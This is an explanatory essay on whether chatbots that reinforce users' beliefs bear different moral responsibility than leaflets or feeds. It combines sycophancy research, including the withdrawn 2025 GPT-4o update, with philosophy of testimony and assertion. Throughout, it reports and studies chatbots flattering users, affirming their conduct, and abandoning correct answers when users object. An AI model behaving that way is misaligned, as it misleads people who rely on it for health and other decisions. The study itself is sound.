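# Is a chatbot that reinforces a user's beliefs morally different from a medium that does the same?

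## Fixed texts, feeds and chatbots: what is being compared

A chatbot is a conversational product, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that composes a new reply to each message. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. People consult chatbots about their health, money and quarrels, often with an opinion already in mind. Sometimes the reply makes them more confident of something they already believed or suspected. This effect, called belief reinforcement, is much older than chatbots, and books, newspapers and video feeds also produce it. The dispute is over whether it matters morally that a chatbot reinforces a belief by answering the person, and in particular whether this changes who is responsible for the belief and for what the person then does.

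Suppose a woman has had headaches since her electricity company recently installed a smart meter, which sends its readings by radio. She suspects the meter, though it is harmless. She reads in a campaign group's leaflet that smart meters cause headaches. That evening her video feed shows her several clips of people saying the same. Then she tells a chatbot that her headaches began the week the meter was installed, and asks whether the meter could be the cause. The chatbot replies, "Yes, your suspicion makes sense." The leaflet, the clips and the reply each leave her a little surer that the meter is to blame.

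### How each one reaches her

A campaign group writes a leaflet months in advance and sends the same words to every household in a street. The group chooses the claim and knows nothing about the individual reader. A book is also written in advance, with the same text for every reader, by someone who doesn't know them.

Other people made the clips, and a recommender system, software that ranks existing items for each user, put them at the top of her screen. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes the process in four stages. The platform removes or flags items that break its rules. It cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might plausibly interest this user. It scores each of those, and finally it reshuffles the list so that, for instance, one creator does not fill it. The score is mostly a forecast of behaviour. A simplified version, which Brown takes from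 Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, looks like this:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

As an invented example, suppose the system predicts a 20 per cent chance that she will like a clip that blames smart meters, a 10 per cent chance that she will comment and a 5 per cent chance that she will share it. It also predicts half a minute of viewing and a 10 per cent chance that the clip is low-quality news. With viewing time in minutes, the clip scores 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 2.0 − 0.7 = 2.3. A physicist's explanation of radio waves, with chances of 10, 2 and 1 per cent, 18 seconds of viewing and no penalty, scores 1.46, so it ranks lower. No term measures whether the meter causes headaches. The penalties come closest, and because of them Brown accepts that no real platform ranks by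 engagement alone. TikTok similarly describes its feed as ranking videos by how likely the user is to interact with each one, and Meta combines its predictions into a relevance score for each post.

The chatbot generated its sentence only after she asked. The model receives her message together with the earlier turns of the conversation, the company's standing instructions and, in some products, stored notes about her. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment; the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. No employee wrote "Yes, your suspicion makes sense", and none read it before she did. The reply also depends on her wording. If she had asked what commonly causes headaches, without mentioning the meter, she might have received a list that did not include meters.

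Feeds and chatbots can run on similar technology. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the code that the social network X released in January 2026 ranks posts with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, adapted from Grok-1. Any moral difference between a feed and a chatbot therefore has to come from what they show the user, not from the underlying technology.

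### Why chatbots tend to agree

Another model might have answered her differently, but a yes was likely. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, whether or not the user is right, sycophancy. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading consumer chatbots of September 2026. Each message leaned one way on a decision of the kind economists study. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. Many such decisions have no correct answer, though, so a reply that favours the user's side need not be wrong.

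Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster's conduct in 51 per cent of cases. On open-ended requests for advice, they endorsed what the user had done or proposed 48 per cent more often than human respondents did.

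The usual explanation is training. A developer begins with a base model that has learned only to continue text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Next, the model replies to prompts, the company rates the replies, and further training makes highly rated replies more likely. The ratings combine several signals, including whether users like a reply and whether it is correct, helpful and safe.

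If the people who rate replies prefer the ones that agree with them, agreement earns reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what follows (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for training on such ratings). In their idealised version, training changes the probability of a reply y to a message x into

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x)

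Here π_base is the probability before this training, r is the learned reward, β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the base model agrees with the woman in half its replies and corrects her in the other half, and agreement earns one unit more reward, then β = 1 raises the share of agreeing replies from 50 to 73 per cent, and β = 2 raises it to 88. The training changes this share most when the base model was undecided. If the base model had agreed with her only 1 per cent of the time, β = 1 would raise the share to less than 3 per cent.

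Something like this happened in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that the clicks had probably amplified a shift towards agreeable answers, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It withdrew the update within days.

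Ratings may not be the main cause, however. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Training on preferences between replies raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, and by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Most of the sycophancy was already present after the models learned from example replies. But the researchers acknowledge that a sizable part of those examples was written by larger commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training. The raters' preference for agreement could have entered through those examples.

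In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) resolve part of the disagreement by separating deference to a claim in the prompt from giving up a correct answer when the user objects. They tested the first by putting a wrong claim beside a multiple-choice question, and the second by objecting after the model had answered correctly. Even base models shifted towards the claim in the prompt, and they shifted further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Giving up a correct answer was mostly rare in the base models but appeared in every model with later training. Older findings that seemed to conflict are consistent with this distinction. Perez and colleagues (2022), who found that pretrained models agreed with users' stated opinions, had measured deference to the prompt. Hong and colleagues (2025), who found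 that alignment training made sycophancy worse, had measured whether models gave in to objections.

The woman put her suspicion in her message, so the chatbot's tendency to agree with it may come from the base model. If the chatbot had first called the meter harmless and then given in when she protested, later training would be the more likely source. This is an extrapolation, because both studies used open models and she would probably be using a commercial one. But the cause matters for responsibility. A company can describe training on ratings as giving people what they like, but it cannot say that as easily about example replies, which it selected itself. Yang and colleagues also conclude that the more the examples matter, the more sycophancy can be attributed to developers' decisions.

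Companies also seem to have a commercial reason to keep chatbots about as agreeable as they are now, but little reason to make them more so. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants trusted sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. But when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed a chatbot to be more sycophantic than usual, participants found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

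### Which differences could matter

| | Leaflet | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who composes the words | The campaign group, in advance | The makers of the clips, in advance | The model, after her message arrives |
| Addressed to her | No | The selection is for her, the clips are for anyone | Yes |
| Responds to her reasons | No | No, only to her behaviour | Yes |
| Endorses her claim | The general claim, not her case | The clips do, the ranking does not | Yes, her own suspicion |
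| Memory | None | What she watched, liked and skipped | This conversation, sometimes earlier ones |
| Scale | One print run | Up to a billion people or more | Up to a billion people a week |

Feeds and chatbots can both be personal, so personalisation alone does not distinguish them. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) places recommender systems on a range from simple popularity rankings to models that predict one individual's behaviour from her past. After a year of use, a person's feed may fit her more closely than a chatbot's reply to her first message.

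The number of users doesn't distinguish chatbots from feeds either. TikTok has more than a billion users a month. ChatGPT had 500 million a week when OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared in April 2025, and by the count Conlon and Schwardmann cite, it reached a billion in 2026. Scale matters mainly because many people depend on a few models. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) point out in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* that one update to a popular model can move beliefs in the same direction across a population.

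The feed has no access to her reasons. It registers that she watched a clip to the end, but she cannot tell it the fact that impresses her most, that the headaches began in the week of the installation. A chatbot can respond to that fact. Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), in *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, list the habits that make such an exchange feel like conversation: turn-taking, paraphrase of what the user has said, follow-up questions, affirmations and the pronoun "I". Paraphrase can contribute much of that feeling. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found a reflective summary of the user's words in 36.3 per cent of the chatbots' messages, though its logs do not represent ordinary use. The chatbots often went beyond repeating the user's idea, extending it and calling it important.

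Composition matters for a related reason. A neighbour who tells the woman that meters cause headaches is passing on a belief he holds. Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with a language model, which generates or frames a claim that the user might never have arrived at alone. She could, in principle, ask the people who made the leaflet and the clips what they meant, but the company behind the chatbot never considered her meter.

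The three also differ in what they affirm. A clip's high place in her feed reflects a prediction that she will watch it, not a claim that it is true. The leaflet does make a claim, but about meters in general. Only the chatbot's reply is about her own suspicion, and even that reply is ambiguous, because "makes sense" can mean that the suspicion is probably correct or merely that it is understandable. With a headache, she may not stop to ask which is meant. Cheng and colleagues count both as affirmation, because a reply can validate the person without accepting any factual claim.

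Memory could strengthen all of this if the chatbot treats the meter as an established cause when the user returns next week. The evidence is thin so far. OpenAI reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

Leaflets and feeds are media. They carry or select content that others have made or that someone fixed in advance. A chatbot is an interlocutor, meaning that it takes part in a conversation and replies to what the user has just said. An interlocutor in this sense need not have a mind. Maeda and Quan-Haase, for example, regard the reciprocity of conversations with chatbots as an illusion that the user helps to create. Whether an interlocutor without a mind can take on any of a speaker's duties is disputed.

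### Three questions about responsibility

Suppose the woman now pays an electrician to remove the meter and puts off seeing a doctor. "Who is responsible?" combines three questions that can have different answers.

Whether the chatbot itself can be responsible depends on what it takes to be an agent who can answer for an act, and a fluent reply does not settle that. Its makers chose the data, the reward signals and when to release it, so they could owe her something even if the chatbot is no more an agent than the leaflet is. Guingrich and colleagues hold that people own their beliefs and are responsible for the reasons that support them. On that view, she bears some responsibility too, because she asked a leading question and took the first answer. These shares of responsibility do not have to add up to a fixed total, just as a driver who leaves off her seat belt does not reduce what the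 carmaker owed her in the design of the brakes.

Blame for past harm also differs from a duty of care for the future. Blame depends on what someone knew or should have known, and could have done, at the time. A company can have a duty of care without having done anything wrong before, because that duty depends on who is in a position to prevent the next harm.

The GPT-4o update shows the difference between blame for a past failure and responsibility for preventing another. Before the release, OpenAI's formal evaluations looked good and the users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test before release measured it. OpenAI launched the update and later called that "the wrong call". How much blame it deserves is open to argument, because the warning signs were vague and the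 metrics were favourable. Its responsibility since then is clearer, because it undertook to test for sycophancy before release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. A repeat would also be harder to excuse, since OpenAI has described the failure in public and could hardly claim that it did not know to look for it.

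## The view that a chatbot which answers takes on a speaker's duties

OpenAI's commitment to test for sycophancy, like a carmaker's commitment to test brakes, protects every user alike, and it would make sense even if nothing a chatbot produced counted as speech. Other duties arise only from speaking to someone. If a man tells his neighbour that the bridge is open, he owes her something that he doesn't owe the rest of the town, and she is the one who may complain if he was careless. Philosophers call a duty directed when someone owes it to a particular person and would wrong that person by breaking it. The strongest argument that the chatbot differs in kind from the leaflet is that answering the woman with the headaches creates directed duties to her, beyond anything a leaflet's author owes its readers.

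Most of the theories behind this view are about people talking to people. The view is most open to attack where it extends them to chatbots.

### What a teller offers

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone something so that they may believe it on the teller's word. On one account, people learn from testimony because a speaker's words are evidence like any other. A friend's remark that the shop closes early is evidence that it does, just as dark clouds are evidence of rain, because she is usually right about such things.

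A chatbot's reply can be evidence in the same sense, but a yes from an agreeable chatbot is weak evidence. Suppose the woman starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the meter is to blame. If the chatbot would say yes 90 per cent of the time when she is right and 70 per cent when she is wrong, its yes should raise her estimate only to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.63), or 12.5 per cent. If she becomes much surer than that, she has misjudged her evidence, as she might misread a barometer. The instrument has not wronged her, though she may have a complaint against whoever sold her a bad one.

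According to the assurance view, this leaves out what is special about being told something. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. By telling someone something, a speaker openly takes responsibility for its truth, which gives the hearer a reason to believe it. An assurance exists only because the speaker freely gives it, whereas ordinary evidence does not depend on anyone offering it. A doctor's frown over a scan, for example, is informative whether or not she meant the patient to see it.

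Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, makes the idea more exact. A speaker tells a hearer something when the hearer recognises that the speaker, in asserting it, intends him to gain a provisional reason to believe it through that very recognition. Hinchman defends this definition by looking at what goes wrong when trust fails. Suppose a woman tells a man who needs to know the time that it is noon. Her word gives him only a provisional reason to believe it, since he may know that her watch runs fast. If he gives her word no weight, he slights her, unless he doubts only her watch. If he merely overhears her tell someone else, he can ignore her without slighting her. The hearer has a matching claim on the speaker. Unlike an eavesdropper, he may ask for her reasons and, if she has none, complain that she misled him.

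Speakers sometimes try to avoid this commitment. In one of Hinchman's examples, Stephen wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother, but he expects a row if he tells her, so he wonders aloud, as if to himself, whether some of the remarks were a little cruel. Anna may draw the conclusion, but he has not invited her to take his word for it. A speaker can also withdraw the invitation openly, by saying "don't take my word for it" and naming a book in which the hearer can check. Hinchman holds that the speaker then still asserts the claim but no longer tells it to the hearer. The standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes resembles this withdrawal, but it accompanies every reply, sound or unsound, and does not help the woman check this one.

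On the assurance view, a careless speaker wrongs a hearer who takes her word. The wrong need not depend on the outcome. Hinchman points out in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* that someone can do exactly what another person trusted him to do and still betray her trust, for instance if he did it only under coercion. By the same reasoning, an adviser who would have agreed with the woman whatever she suspected has let her down even if her suspicion is correct. On the evidence account, the adviser's agreement is only weak evidence, which does not explain why she would resent it.

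Philosophers dispute whether an assurance is a different kind of reason from evidence. Graham (2020), in a review of Moran's *The Exchange of Words*, raises the possibility that it is not. People who give their word usually risk their reputation, and that risk could be what makes their word informative. But the case for a speaker's duties depends only on the moral half of the assurance view, that telling people something gives them a right to complain if the teller was careless. That could be true even if an assurance is a kind of evidence.

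### When a missing objection counts as agreement

The woman made a claim before the chatbot did, and listeners have duties too. In *Conversational Pressure* (2020), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that in a cooperative conversation, a speaker may presume that a hearer who stays silent has not rejected what the speaker asserted. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) sets out this rule in detail and gives an example. Charly says that Queen's best-selling single was "Killer Queen". Burcu knows that it was "Bohemian Rhapsody" but says nothing, so Charly may presume that Burcu does not disagree. If the purpose of the conversation is to exchange reliable information, Goldberg allows Charly to presume that Burcu believes it too. The presumption no longer holds if something else explains the silence better, such as a trivial topic, a rule of politeness or fear of the consequences.

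In *Silence and Objecting*, Lackey (2018) thinks there are too many such explanations for the rule to hold. People keep quiet because they are shy or tired, because they save their objections for occasions when someone will listen, or because it would be too risky to contradict a person with power over them. Other people usually cannot tell which reason applies. Goldberg replies in *Silence Misinterpreted* that the presumption helps explain what is wrong with silencing people, because under it those who dare not object seem to accept what they reject.

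Most of Lackey's explanations for a missing objection do not apply to a chatbot, which is never tired and has no job to lose, so a user has fewer innocent explanations than she would have with a colleague. But training may have made the chatbot more likely to agree, which Lackey had no reason to consider. If so, the missing objection may reveal little about the meter. A user who knows this can give it less weight, but someone who asks a chatbot about her headaches may never have heard of sycophancy.

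A chatbot is hardly ever silent, since it answers almost every message, but it can leave a claim unchallenged while saying something else. Klieber notes that this kind of silence needs separate treatment. The philosopher David Lewis's idea of accommodation can provide it. As Langton (2015) explains in *How to Get a Norm from a Speech Act*, Lewis compared a conversation to a game with a score, which includes the speakers' common ground, or what they take for granted. Unlike baseball players, speakers can often change the score by acting as if it were different. For example, "Even George could win" is acceptable only if George is not a leading candidate. If someone says it and nobody protests, it becomes part of the common ground that George is an outsider, although nobody stated this or argued for it.

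Suppose the woman next asks, "How do I get my supplier to remove the meter that's giving me headaches?" Her question presupposes that the meter causes her headaches. A list of steps with a draft letter would leave that diagnosis unchallenged, and later replies could build on it, even if the chatbot never stated it. The woman can also accommodate what the chatbot presupposes. If the reply mentions what "other people with your sensitivity" have tried, she has to assume she has a sensitivity to make sense of the sentence.

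Someone who notices a false claim passing in this way may have a duty to object. Lackey (2018), in *The Duty to Object*, bases this duty partly on the harm that false claims can do and partly on the value of true belief. If someone knows that a colleague's data set is wrong and says nothing, the colleague may fairly be angry, even if nothing practical depends on the data. The duty has limits, because nobody could correct every falsehood. It is weaker when someone else has already objected. It is stronger for people with more authority, so a paediatrician has more of a duty than the average citizen to object to false claims about vaccines.

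By these standards, the duty to object in the smart-meter case would be strong, because no one else is in the conversation to object and a correction takes only a sentence. But Lackey also compares this duty with charity, which leaves people some choice about when and whom to help, and she suggests that the duty may belong to groups. Such a duty is not obviously owed to the woman, just as no particular charity can demand a particular person's money. A supporter of the speaker's duties can answer that this freedom disappears when one person puts a direct question to one respondent, because no other member of a group is there to correct a mistake the respondent ignores.

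### What a leaflet's author owes

The leaflet cannot accept or reject anything the woman says. If she remarks while reading it that her headaches began in the week of the installation, the lack of contradiction is no sign of agreement, because the campaign group never heard her. Goldberg's presumption applies only to an audience that has observed the assertion. A headline such as "Why smart meters make us ill" can introduce a presupposition of its own, but the leaflet cannot adopt hers. However often she reads it, her diagnosis does not become common ground between her and the group. The people who made the clips in her feed have not heard her either.

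The assurance view separates the leaflet from the chatbot less sharply. Hinchman allows that a writer can tell something to the readers of a journal. The campaign group can likewise tell its readers that smart meters cause headaches, and those readers may complain if it had no grounds for the claim. But the duty to have grounds concerns the general claim, and the group owes it equally to every reader. It does not require the group to consider when one woman's headaches began or what else might explain them.

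The difference in kind therefore lies mainly in the duties that come with responding, which are to notice what a person has taken for granted and to object if it is false. This is awkward for the view because the chatbot, unlike the leaflet, may not have a speaker behind it.

### Whether a chatbot can assert

To assert something is to put it forward as true in a way that makes the speaker answerable for it. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intention, which it cannot plausibly have. On their view, a chatbot's reply such as "Yes, your suspicion makes sense" has no more literal meaning than the same letters blown into sand by the wind, so it is not even a candidate for assertion.

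Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, propose two different conditions. An entity can assert only if its outputs have descriptive functions and the agents it interacts with can sanction it. A function is roughly what something is for. A fuel gauge's function is to show how much fuel is left, even when it sticks and shows the wrong level. Similarly, an output can be false and still have the function of describing the world.

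A model that has only been pretrained fails the first condition, according to Butlin and Viebahn. Pretraining rewards likely continuations of a text whether they are true or false. Models that developers have fine-tuned for correctness, or for groundedness (roughly, keeping to reliable sources), may meet the condition. But Butlin and Viebahn hold that even these models fail the second condition, which follows from assertion being a social practice with norms. People who are often wrong lose credibility, and people who lie may lose friends, but the model faces no comparable consequences.

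It is hard to tell whether the woman's chatbot meets the first condition. OpenAI's training rewarded correct replies, but it also rewarded replies that users liked, so the function of a yes may be to describe the world, to please the user, or both. If the function depended only on the training, a company could free its chatbot from the norms of assertion by training it to flatter, which would be odd. A human flatterer says yes to please, but those norms still apply to him because he asserts something by presenting it as true. It seems better to say that the function also depends on how a company offers its product and how people use it. If a company promotes a chatbot as a source of answers about health, the function of its replies about headaches is to describe the world, even if the training also rewarded flattery.

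The second condition is harder to meet. The woman can scold the chatbot, close her account or click the thumbs-down button. Scolding may produce an apology, but the model loses nothing by apologizing, and her next conversation may start with no record of it. If she closes her account, the company loses a customer. The click may help to change a later model, but repairing a machine after a fault is not the same as holding it to account. A chatbot with memory comes a little closer, because her complaint can affect how the same product responds to her next week, but it still has nothing obvious to lose.

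Leighton argues in *Do LLMs Speak?* that taking part in language requires less than this. Theories of meaning differ on whether meaning requires intentions, causal links to the world or biological functions. But Leighton argues that they share a core idea, that people use language to coordinate, draw inferences and correct one another. Language models already contribute to this. When a model answers that the capital of France is Paris, a user can plan a trip and infer that Paris is in France, and the model adjusts its answer if someone corrects it. A strict demand for communicative intentions would also exclude a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a biscuit. Leighton concludes that language models do take part in linguistic practice, which requires only that a system respond to norms. But responsible speakers also treat their claims as commitments for which others can hold them to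 account, and Leighton thinks that language models cannot do this.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a more sceptical conclusion using the theory of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On this theory, anyone who speaks to reach an understanding claims that what they say is true and appropriate, and that they are sincere. These claims rest, respectively, on experience of the world, a place in a society of equals and an inner life, all of which a chatbot lacks. Monti calls chatbots linguistic machines, which perform in conversation without being communicative agents. A chatbot's agreement with a user would then carry only a second-hand claim to truth, derived from the human-written texts the developer trained it on.

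Leighton and Monti disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that chatbots can perform well in conversation and deny that chatbots are responsible agents. They disagree largely about what participation in language requires. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace disputes about these models' capacities to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition, so better chatbots alone are unlikely to settle this dispute.

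The chatbot's yes therefore has many of the outward features of an assertion. It answers the woman's own claim, she can act on it, and she can challenge it. But perhaps no one has undertaken to answer for it. And if the chatbot has no intention for her to recognise, its yes is not telling in Hinchman's strict sense. Anyone who holds that the chatbot owes her something has to rely on the outward features or find the undertaking elsewhere.

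### From assertion to duty

Even if the chatbot could assert things, it might not owe the woman anything. Hinchman holds that only telling someone something, not merely asserting it, gives them a right to complain of being misled. This is the smaller difficulty, since the reply was at least addressed to her. The larger one is that something can be open to sanction without having duties. An owner can scold a dog for stealing sausages, and the dog may stop, but it never had a duty to leave them alone. Being open to sanction doesn't seem enough to give something a duty, because an agent with a duty must be able to see a demand as a reason to act, and not merely as something unpleasant to avoid.

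The best reply is to ask how people become speakers. *Chatting with Bots* places chatbots in an intermediate category, as proto-assertors. Young children are a helpful comparison. Adults ask a three-year-old whether her story is really true, and they expect her to take it back if it isn't, long before she understands how a falsehood can wrong someone. The standard applies to her because others may rely on what she says, though her limited understanding reduces how much anyone should blame her. If a neighbour believes her story and goes out searching for a cat that was asleep indoors, her parents apologise.

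On this reply, the standard for a good answer depends on the hearer's situation, while blame for a bad one depends on the speaker's understanding. The woman asked a direct question about her health and was likely to act on the answer. She should have been told that smart meters do not cause headaches, that the timing may be a coincidence and that a doctor could look for other causes. If the chatbot did not tell her this, she has a fair complaint, even if she should not direct it at the chatbot. She might direct it at the company instead, if the company speaks through its chatbot as a firm speaks through a spokesperson. Fictionalists would say that she was only taking part in a pretence that the chatbot speaks.

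The comparison with children breaks down in one respect, because a child gradually learns which objections deserve a change of mind, while a sycophantic chatbot may give way to any objection, even when it was right. If anyone can get it to apologize for anything, its apologies don't show that it is answerable for what it says. To answer for its claims even in this thin sense, a chatbot must be able to change its reply when given reasons, and must not change it just because the user insists. Suppose it has told the woman that the meter is harmless. If she answers, "I know my own body," it should stand by what it said. If she mentions that a new gas boiler was installed the same week, it should stop suggesting a coincidence and warn her at once about carbon monoxide.

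## The view that a chatbot is an instrument and nobody is speaking

Some philosophers and social scientists see a chatbot as an instrument, like a carbon monoxide alarm, except that its readings are sentences. If an alarm warned the woman that her boiler was leaking, nobody would think it had spoken to her. On this view, nobody told her that her suspicion made sense either, so nobody owes her what a speaker owes a hearer.

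Goldberg, in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief* (2012), defends the contrast behind this view, between relying on testimony and relying on an instrument. If a woman takes a neighbour's word that a bridge is open, the quality of her belief depends partly on how carefully he formed his own, so anyone assessing her belief has to look at both of them. When she reads the time from a clock, only her own reliance on it is open to assessment, because the clock has no beliefs. Goldberg calls beliefs formed in this second way instrument-based.

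Four arguments put the chatbot with the clock. They rest on different grounds, so one can fail without taking the others with it.

### Claims that nobody answers for

Writers on AI often worry about a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for someone to answer but no one meets the usual conditions for being responsible. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that the same gap affects what people may believe. A machine that only lists targets, for soldiers who attack them as a matter of routine, is as troubling as one that fires. Their argument runs as follows:

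1. To assert something is to act, and whoever does so becomes answerable for the claim.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. So a machine cannot assert anything, and its output is not testimony.
4. So its output gives people a reason for belief only if a human being vouches for it.

The idea that asserters become answerable comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone who claims that a pipe is pure copper is also committed to the claims that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium, and she has to defend what she said if challenged. She also has to act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run, has not grasped what the sentence means. Sparrow and Flenady accept that ChatGPT can trace some connections between concepts, for example that red things are coloured, but they argue that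 it cannot stop at a red light or answer for failing to. The claim about stopping is weak, since a language model connected to a car could stop. Making a model answerable for a failure would be harder, and Butlin and Viebahn, who start from a different theory, also make assertion depend on the possibility of sanction.

Sparrow and Flenady think that nobody can hold a machine responsible because responsibility makes sense only where remorse and punishment do, and people recognise remorse in faces, voices and bodies. Nobody could tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet was sorry. This explanation may exclude too much, because people hold companies responsible and companies have no faces either, though they do have people in them. But the argument needs only the conclusion that machines are not moral agents, whatever the reason. An apology on the screen does little to challenge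 that conclusion. *Beyond bullshit* describes a conversation in which a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an answer "the other day" had been wrong and had cost the user $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to help make things right, and it asked what the topic had been.

Even if a chatbot's output is not testimony, it may still give a user reason to believe something. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. The parrot works as a measuring instrument, which labels things without describing them. Someone who knows how reliable it is can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, and add that this person is then responsible for the inference. So a user who has tested a machine herself can learn from it without anyone else's backing.

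But the woman with the headaches has not run such tests, so she depends on someone who has. That person does not need to understand how the machine works internally, but must be able to tell whether it is working properly and have a record of sound judgement. If others dispute the result, "the machine said so" excuses the person who vouched for it but does not justify the claim. Because any community may later find that it trusted a machine too readily, Sparrow and Flenady conclude that people can only cover the gap without closing it.

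A post on the forum LessWrong, *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people check one another's claims. People who assert things stake their reputations, and others remember who is reliable about what, ask follow-up questions and trace rumours to their origin. If Bob and Carol both accuse Alice, it matters whether both heard it from Eve. A model's sentence, by contrast, is "said by no one, to no one". The post mainly criticises people who publish generated text as their own. Some commenters objected that models do investigate and correct themselves, or that whoever posts a text is responsible for it anyway.

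One comment shows where the argument applies. A 2,000-digit number that refutes a mathematical conjecture is just as valuable if a model produced it, because anyone can check it, but a model-generated collection of war veterans' memories is worthless, because its value depends on someone having been there. The claim that smart meters cause headaches is more like the number, since the woman can look for evidence elsewhere. "Your suspicion makes sense" is more like the memories, because it sounds like the verdict of someone who has weighed her case and loses most of its value if no one has.

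### Cooperation without respect

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation as a joint activity, in which each party contributes what the shared purpose requires. Almotahari thinks this takes discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation and to speak accordingly. In the central cases of assertion, people pass on knowledge by cooperating in this way. If language models cannot have discursive respect, they cannot cooperate in Grice's sense, and so they cannot assert.

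Almotahari argues that chatbots have no discursive respect for their users, since users owe them none. In a joint undertaking, someone who accepts respect without returning it is a freeloader, so if chatbots had discursive respect for their users, the users would owe it in return. A man who walks away while a friend is in mid-sentence owes her an explanation or an apology, but he owes a chatbot nothing if he closes the browser tab while it is replying. Some people do feel that they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares them to gamers who dislike hurting a virtual dog because the pretence affects their feelings, even though they know the dog is not real.

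Almotahari is surely right about the tab, but his inference is less secure. He allows that an adult can have discursive respect for a very young child who owes none in return, because the two are so unequal. Chatbots and users are unequal too. A system could be reliably disposed to serve a user's purpose without having any interests that she could slight. He would not call that disposition respect, since it puts nobody under an obligation. But then the chatbot lacks moral standing, and it might still serve her purpose well without it.

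Sycophancy supports his conclusion more directly. The woman wants to find out what is causing her headaches, but the chatbot was trained partly to give replies that please users. Developers could in principle remove this fault through training, but it still wouldn't be wrong for her to close the tab, however accurate the replies became.

An objection by the philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller also concerns accuracy. They argue that passengers learn the same thing from an airport announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it, and ask why only the employee's should count as an assertion. Almotahari answers that the passengers learn it in different ways. They can rely on the employee because she is cooperating with them, and on the computer because it is reliable, much as macaques learn from one another's signals. Almotahari can therefore reserve assertion for people, but must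 admit that a listener can gain knowledge without it.

### A game of make-believe

If nobody is speaking, it is puzzling that people can converse with chatbots and learn from them. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains this as a game of make-believe. On this view, the text is literally meaningless but has a meaning within the game. Mallory borrows the philosopher Kendall Walton's notion of a prop, an object that settles what the players are to imagine. A banana can serve as the dagger that kills Caesar, regardless of why it was grown. In the same way, a string of words can make it part of the game that the chatbot, as a character, has answered a question, although no one meant anything by the words.

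Some games of this kind teach people about the real world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot can find it on a map by picturing a boot. People put questions to a pocket calculator and read its marks as answers. They learn from it because the marks reliably match the correct sums. People play a similar game when they consult a spirit through a Ouija board, but nobody learns about the world that way.

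Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning patients' remarks into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. He took this as a sign of delusional thinking. Mallory doubts this, because if the secretary had really believed that the program understood her, she should have thought she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she probably wanted privacy while typing about personal matters, though he grants that Weizenbaum was there and he was not. Strong emotion would not settle whether she believed the program understood her either, since Krueger and Roberts (2024), in *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, hold that people can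 have real feelings while only pretending that a chatbot has a life of its own.

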